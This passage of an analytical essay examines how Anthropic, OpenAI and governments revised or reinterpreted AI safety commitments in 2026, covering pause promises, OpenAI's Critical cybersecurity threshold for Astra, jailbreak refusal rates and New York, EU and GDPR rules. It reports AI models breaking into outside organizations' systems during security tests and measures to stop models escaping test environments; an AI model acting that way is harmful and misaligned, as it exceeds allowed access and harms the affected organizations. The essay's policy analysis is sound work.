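2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. It would then have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot.
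3. It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment that the company won't follow. They initially reacted rather negatively, and their final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and whether other companies use it as an excuse to promise less. Losing the pause troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

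Williams and Freund do not discuss one objection to their second option. The pressure to play down a model's added risk remains under the third option, because Anthropic can still justify releasing a model on the ground that it adds little to the risk from its rivals. But under that option, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must approve a report that relies on this reasoning. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without risking its position, for example by setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing highly capable models, both of which were compatible with dropping the pause.

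### A policy under revision

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months, compared with three revisions in the 29 months between the first version and version 3.0. Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8. The main parts stayed the same, including the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors. Karnofsky had wanted the policy to be easier to correct, and it evidently is. But frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to know which text to hold the company to.

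The Roadmap provided an early test of achievable goals. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by the start of 2027. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic said it was moderately confident it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September.

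Anthropic's early completion of its jailbreak goal supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can make progress on a specific goal without threatening itself with a pause. But this is only one goal, Anthropic judged the result itself, and finishing early may mean that the goal wasn't very ambitious. The old policy had also worked for jailbreaks. Security against states, where the old policy had stalled, is a harder test.

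### The pauses of summer 2026

Within months of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its work. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. It discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also built a system to stop any model that appears to be trying to escape its test environment, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

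These pauses show that a company can stop risky work without a binding rule. They are weaker evidence about the old promise, which was meant to apply before any harm occurred. Anthropic acted after its models had attacked real organizations, when it also had to protect its reputation and avoid further liability. It also did not halt all training of more capable models, which the old policy could have required.

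### The six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began to argue in September that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic's October Roadmap added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

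On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In an explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) than the company had at the time. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

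Anthropic used the time for safety and security work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A CNN report carried by Scripps News adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

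The old policy required a pause until Anthropic had safeguards that it could not build for years, while version 3.0 set reachable goals without requiring a pause. In November, Anthropic combined a reachable goal with a pause. Six weeks is far too short to reach Security Level 5, so the company was presumably aiming for something much more modest. This suggests that Karnofsky was right to want achievable targets, but that a company can set them and still delay its models.

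Karnofsky's forecast of how a pause would look was less accurate. Anthropic acted without proof that its next model would be dangerous, yet investors did not treat it as deluded, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. One day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence of what a pause costs, and the same essay contained other news. The political climate had also changed since February, because AI models from several companies had broken into outside systems. Karnofsky had limited his forecast to the climate of early 2026 and said a pause might make sense later.

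The delay was also small, at six weeks, though Amodei called it very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But the company chose the length itself. Karnofsky had doubted only that any developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one, and nothing in Amodei's account suggests that the Responsible Scaling Policy required the delay.

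The delay had some effect as a warning. Newspapers and broadcasters covered it widely, and it gave Amodei an occasion to propose legislation that would let regulators block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill proposing one, so the delay drew attention to an existing demand and may not have created new support. It also came with a reassurance that nothing had gone wrong, which made it less alarming. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time.

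In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would release models almost regardless of which safeguards were available, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay counts somewhat against his prediction, but it is hardly an extended pause, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure its cost.

In the November essay, Amodei still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." This resembles the 2023 promise without its thresholds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it could not. The old policy at least required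 staff to compare a model's abilities with published thresholds.

Anthropic may now be close to that threshold. A few weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers, who had reviewed internal data at Anthropic's invitation, believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one is also a doubling, but it uses the 2018–2024 rate as its baseline and covers AI progress as a whole, so the two measures could differ. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold would have subjected Anthropic to a requirement for safeguards that Karnofsky thought would take years, whereas version 3.0 requires it to pursue the goals in its Roadmap.

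So the delay does not show what Anthropic would have done under a binding rule. It might have paused for much longer, used its escape clause, or found reasons to say that it had not reached the threshold. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will make that judgment itself, and the outside evaluators now working inside the company may not be able to check it fully. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given such evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

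## What OpenAI and other developers did with their own thresholds

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before having to keep it. OpenAI had a similar rule in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which required it to stop developing a model at the highest level of danger until it had worked out which safeguards the model needed. In August 2026, one of OpenAI's models came close to triggering that rule, and OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later.

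### The 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. Staff would grade each model without its safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower. If that grade was critical, OpenAI had to stop developing the model until better safeguards brought the grade down.

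The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept only the top two levels, High and Critical, and applied them only to the model's abilities. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately, and they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
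| What the level describes | The danger left after safeguards | What the model can do |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower the grade to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Releasing a Critical model | Only if safeguards lower the grade to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | The same, except that "many hardened real-world critical systems" replaces all software |

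Fortune (2025) contrasted the revision with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above medium risk. That makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Both versions let OpenAI release a very capable model if its safeguards were strong enough. The 2023 version required stricter proof, because staff had to rerun the same tests on the safeguarded model and compare the result with a published definition of medium risk. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice.

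The new definition of Critical in cybersecurity was stricter in one way. One route to Critical under the old definition was finding and exploiting flaws in all software, which probably no model could do. The new definition covered a model that could do this in many important systems, which is much easier to imagine, so the revision made the halt more likely to apply.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision set "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic replied that the revision wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI more or less admitted that it had no worked-out response. Its 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but only an instruction to halt for Critical ones, and the company said it expected to update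 the document before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI had not written the Critical requirement, which is different from setting one that nobody could meet. It could end its own halt by writing the missing standard, and only the phrase "sufficiently minimize" limited how lenient that standard could be.

### The clause about rivals

The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer produced or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened. It could then make the adjustment only if:

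1. it judged that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
2. it would "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment";
3. it kept its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and agreed to "share information to validate this claim."

OpenAI's clause was tighter than Anthropic's at the time in one respect, because Anthropic's let it act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. But Anthropic also had to press the US government to regulate, a requirement OpenAI's clause lacked.

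The third condition protects people less than it seems to, because it compares OpenAI with a company that has already failed to protect its model. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly more. The 1990 Clean Air Act instead measured factories against the cleanest plants. The first condition also becomes easier to meet as more rivals behave carelessly, since each careless rival raises the danger that would exist without OpenAI.

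OpenAI might not need the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Astra was not involved, but a few weeks later it became the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and paused only the internal work on Astra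 that did not yet meet them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, and promised to "evolve" the document but gave no date.

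*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model involved in the break-in had gone unmonitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated it. Capability thresholds depend on staff noticing in time what a model can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which was responsible for that work, in July, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

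On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. Selected organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

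### Whether OpenAI met its own requirement

OpenAI can argue that it never broke the rule. The halt applied to models at the Critical level, and until September 1 OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that level out. By then it had new controls. But the framework also called for extreme caution and extra safeguards with any model that OpenAI forecast would become Critical. OpenAI resumed its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was at a level where development should stop until a standard existed.

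It is doubtful that a standard existed by then. *Path to Astra* requires the safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-defended systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI published test results alongside these aims, but no pass mark that it had set beforehand.

One result shows why a pass mark matters. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, and each has an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is

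1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts. It does show that after a large improvement in one layer, the others may still have to stop many attempts. OpenAI never said what refusal rate would be too low, so outsiders cannot tell from that rate whether the whole system is sufficient.

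OpenAI had also expected to update the framework first, but it did not. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the words "Preparedness Framework" still link to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explained how the company's practices fit laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

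OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) comes closest to a replacement. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, mentions safety cases, and argues that frontier models should train without live internet access. These are probably parts of the rewritten framework OpenAI promised, which it does not appear to have published by early December.

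OpenAI's response is best described as a reinterpretation of the Critical requirement. The company did not announce a lower standard, and *Path to Astra* does not invoke the clause about rivals. In practice, the instruction to halt development became an instruction to pause whatever did not meet new controls, which the company was writing at the same time. Judge Bork's 1987 ruling on hazardous air pollutants also softened a strict duty without changing its text, but he was interpreting a law for an agency and gave his reasons in public, whereas OpenAI interpreted its own rule and then decided that it had complied.

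The reinterpreted rule still constrained OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, and it later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety, which it says hurt its competitive position. Some of these decisions followed security incidents, so the framework was not the only cause. For example, *Path to Astra* presents the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

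The episode also fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. If calling Astra Critical had meant an indefinite halt, OpenAI's staff would have had a strong reason to find that it fell just short. Instead, they found that it was Critical within 25 days of first raising the possibility. But the company announced this only once it was ready to declare the safeguards sufficient, so we can't know whether it would have been as frank if they had been inadequate.

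The 2025 framework allowed a later release that the 2023 framework would probably have prohibited. On November 5 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. Under the 2023 framework, staff would have had to test the version that customers received, and a model designed for such work could hardly have scored medium. The 2025 framework counts careful selection of users as a safeguard. The model has benefits too. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity and has begun to fix.

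### Whether others followed Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic's change in February 2026 feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to promise less. An outside review reported that year in July seemed to support them. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short notice introducing a broadcast, the review found that the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols." The notice does not name the reviewers, describe their method or count the changes.

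Even if the finding is right, it does not show that Anthropic started the trend. That would take evidence that companies weakened their commitments after Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, and preferably that they did so for Anthropic's reasons. Two prominent changes came earlier. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. Google had gone further in February 2025, when it presented the security levels in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's version 3.0 took much the same approach to protection against state hackers a year later.

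But developers do copy one another, so the fear has some basis. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework had partly shaped its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These borrowed procedures made OpenAI's framework more careful. A company could just as easily copy a weaker promise, particularly if a company with a reputation for caution had given up the stronger one.

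OpenAI's conduct after February doesn't fit the fear very well either. It kept the halt in its written framework and added controls during the summer, though incidents and Astra's abilities gave it reasons unrelated to Anthropic. It came closer to Anthropic's position in the autumn, when it began to argue that the most demanding limits should apply to every developer.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

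OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and international standards. On November 22 Pachocki made a more specific suggestion in an essay that Altman endorsed. Developers would agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He proposed to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word or word fragment that actually comes next in a test text of N fragments, then

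perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Under a shared limit, no developer could go below a set perplexity without showing that it had met the agreed milestone.

Pachocki acknowledged the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Training a model to reason step by step also makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its models became much more dangerous. This is presumably why he also wanted other measurements.

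Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such metric and thanked OpenAI for publishing its internal figures to its own real disadvantage. But TechCrunch, cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), pointed out that the figures come from OpenAI's own code and that outsiders cannot verify them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the essay did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki gave one example, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

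Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the suggestion into company policy on November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles. The first is that society should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can monitor what the models are doing.

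The proposal would remove the competitive disadvantage of halting alone, which OpenAI's framework leaves in place. OpenAI said it had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If they all did, the clause about rivals would have little purpose.

The post gives no value for the first threshold and no test that a developer would have to pass. It does not explain who would check the results, what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway, or what part governments would play. "This is a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot," Altman wrote, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The same article quotes OpenAI's warning that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment."

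That is true of any safety standard, but Astra shows why it matters who judges whether the standard is met. If each developer decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, all of them could pass the first threshold the way OpenAI passed its own. If an outside body decides, and finds that nobody can monitor the next generation of models well enough, the threshold would halt the whole industry. OpenAI does not explain in its post whether developers would then have to wait or could ask for a higher limit.

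## AI laws whose requirements were dropped, delayed or left unenforced

OpenAI could reinterpret its own rule within weeks, but governments take longer to back away from a legal requirement and usually leave a public record of who wanted the change. New York dropped the strictest duty in its AI safety law before the law took effect. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. European data-protection law still requires personal data to be accurate. Chatbots may break that rule whenever they invent facts about someone, but regulators do not appear to have penalized a developer for it. In each case, developers or their allies had argued that developers could not comply or could not know whether they were complying.

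### New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with cheaper models that learned from their outputs. It barred large developers from deploying such a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

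A developer could always have obeyed this ban by holding back any model it had doubts about, but there was no agreed way to measure a model's risk or decide how much risk was unreasonable. Opponents of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, had complained that no developer could foresee everything users might do with a model, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. MultiState's *New York’s AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* describes the New York ban as covering models that the developer itself determined to be too dangerous. On that reading, the ban was easier to meet but also easier to evade, because developers judged their own models.

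AI companies and startups pressed for major changes to New York's AI bill and suggested that it follow California's newer law, SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, but does not ban risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text that was almost a copy of SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. She had strong bargaining power because she could veto the bill if its sponsors refused her changes. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it, and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says she has used this practice actively.

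The companies wanted one set of rules instead of two. Hochul gave a similar reason when she signed the act in December 2025, saying that New York and California would share a benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws a week earlier (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The legislature later passed the promised amendments, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026).

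| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, effective January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Size of harm covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
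| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Legislators had to win back part of this. Axios listed the duty to report security incidents as missing from the rewrite, but the final law kept it, along with its 72-hour deadline. California allows developers 15 days. Sources disagree about when the bill lost its requirement for independent audits. Cooley lists an annual audit among the duties that the amendments removed, whereas MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in the bill as introduced, which would mean that legislators had given it up before the June vote.

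The required level of safety therefore fell, and so did the penalties, although the state gained a new office to oversee developers. The goal of preventing catastrophe remains mainly in a definition that triggers paperwork requirements. Under the final law, each large developer writes and publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance with the framework. The law thus punishes the kind of pretense that tempted students in the word-game experiment. It gives developers much less reason to promise anything difficult, since a modest framework is easier to follow and to report on truthfully.

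IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, as saying the act had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation. That is fair if the alternative was no law. California's experience suggests that New York might have ended up without one, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter bill. But a veto threat shows only that the ban lacked a governor's support. Nobody tested whether developers could have complied with it.

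### Europe waits for its technical standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. Companies that supply AI for these uses must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products such as toys were to follow a year later.

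The act leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, so it doesn't have to persuade a regulator from scratch that, for example, its data are good enough. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the date and expected the work to run into 2026, which left companies little or no time to apply the standards. Many member states were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the act.

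In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. The duties would start a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by a final deadline if they weren't. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the final law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the delayed duties would have applied. The duties for uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products on August 2, 2028.

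The standards are voluntary, which weakens the case for the delay. A company could have complied without them by documenting its own methods, and the act lets the Commission write substitute specifications if the standards bodies fail. So the duties were within reach, unlike Security Level 5. But without a standard, a careful company would have had to guess what proof regulators would accept, and might have had to redo the work once the standard appeared. Small firms would have found this hardest.

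Critics also objected to who gained from the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, had found that more than half the members of the committee drafting them came from companies or consultancies. No evidence shows that they stalled deliberately. Still, a rule that starts only when the standards are finished gives the people writing them little reason to hurry, and this was the best argument for the fixed dates. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider Omnibus package as a rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities voiced concern about postponing the core protections and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some of them, such as transparency.

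The postponement leaves the requirements unchanged for new products. But the act mostly exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start date exempts more systems. An employer that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 can keep using it indefinitely without the tool ever having to meet the requirements, and its rejected applicants will have less protection than the original law would have given them. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption and have until 2030 to bring older systems into line.

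The EU has delayed enforcement of the high-risk duties without changing their goal. The same law tightened other rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. Carmakers in the 1970s had to meet interim limits in exchange for extra time, but European suppliers of high-risk AI got extra time without any interim duty. The Commission also ruled out a delay, then proposed one four months later. Companies will remember that reversal when they decide how much to spend on preparing for December 2027.

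### False statements about real people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes them must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

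A chatbot composes answers from patterns in its training data instead of looking up a record that someone could correct, so it will sometimes invent facts about a person. A chatbot that answered ten million questions a day about identifiable people and got 99.9 percent of them right would still give 10,000 false answers daily. Developers can reduce the error rate, but none has brought it to zero.

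In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later after making changes. It let people ask it to erase information they considered inaccurate, but told the authority that correcting the errors was technically impossible for the time being.

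The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about this. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could filter answers to prompts containing the man's name, but only by blocking all information about him.

noyb filed a second, more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. It mixed this false story with his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the product had since gained web search, which made it more accurate. ChatGPT no longer repeated the false story,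 but noyb argued that the model might still contain it.

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT would not write certain names at all. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Filtering by name is a crude remedy because it also blocks everyone else called Brian Hood. In effect, OpenAI was complying by no longer producing text about people with particular names. Lawyers at the privacy group noyb would go further, arguing that companies should not use a system to generate information about people if it cannot do so accurately.

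European regulators have rejected this excuse, at least in principle. In May 2024 their joint task force on ChatGPT reported that warning users about possible errors was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, and that a company cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. Fuller would have found the second point hard to accept as a general rule, but it is easier to defend here because the accuracy rule asks for reasonable steps and a developer can still limit what its chatbot says about private individuals.

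But the regulators have not acted on this view. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became OpenAI's lead regulator after the company set up its European headquarters in Dublin, and the commission took over the Austrian complaint in September 2024. Its former head, Helen Dixon, had warned in 2023 against rushing into chatbot bans that might not stand up. Neither noyb complaint appears to have led to a final decision by early December 2026. Italy did fine OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but mainly over the legal basis for its training data, its openness with users, a data breach and the lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled that fine in 2026.

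The GDPR's accuracy rule has kept its original standard and goal but is almost never enforced, much like section 112 of the Clean Air Act in the 1970s. People can take a regulator to court if it has told them nothing about their complaint for three months, but the regulator can usually prevent this by sending a letter saying that the investigation continues. This makes the right weaker than the deadlines that American environmental groups relied on.

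The rule has still had some effect. OpenAI built its erasure form because of the Italian order, and noyb could make its complaints only because the duty remained in the law. The improvement in accuracy is harder to credit to the rule, since customers everywhere want chatbots that make fewer mistakes. The rule best protects people who discover the falsehood and know how to complain. A job applicant may never learn that a prospective employer read about a conviction the chatbot invented.

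### When a government may stop a model

The American dispute of late 2026 is about the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which New York gave up. It centers on two proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating among lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16.

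| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Role of the courts | The developer can challenge an order after it takes effect | The judge decides first, without deference to Commerce |
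| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Besides an emergency power, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a standard. Evaluators must judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the Act defines as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an evaluator recommends fixes, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. A developer can meet this standard, though two honest evaluators could disagree about whether it had.

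The Secretary can stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk," so a model whose risks merely outweigh its benefits would fail the act's standard without triggering this power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. A developer that defies an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day.

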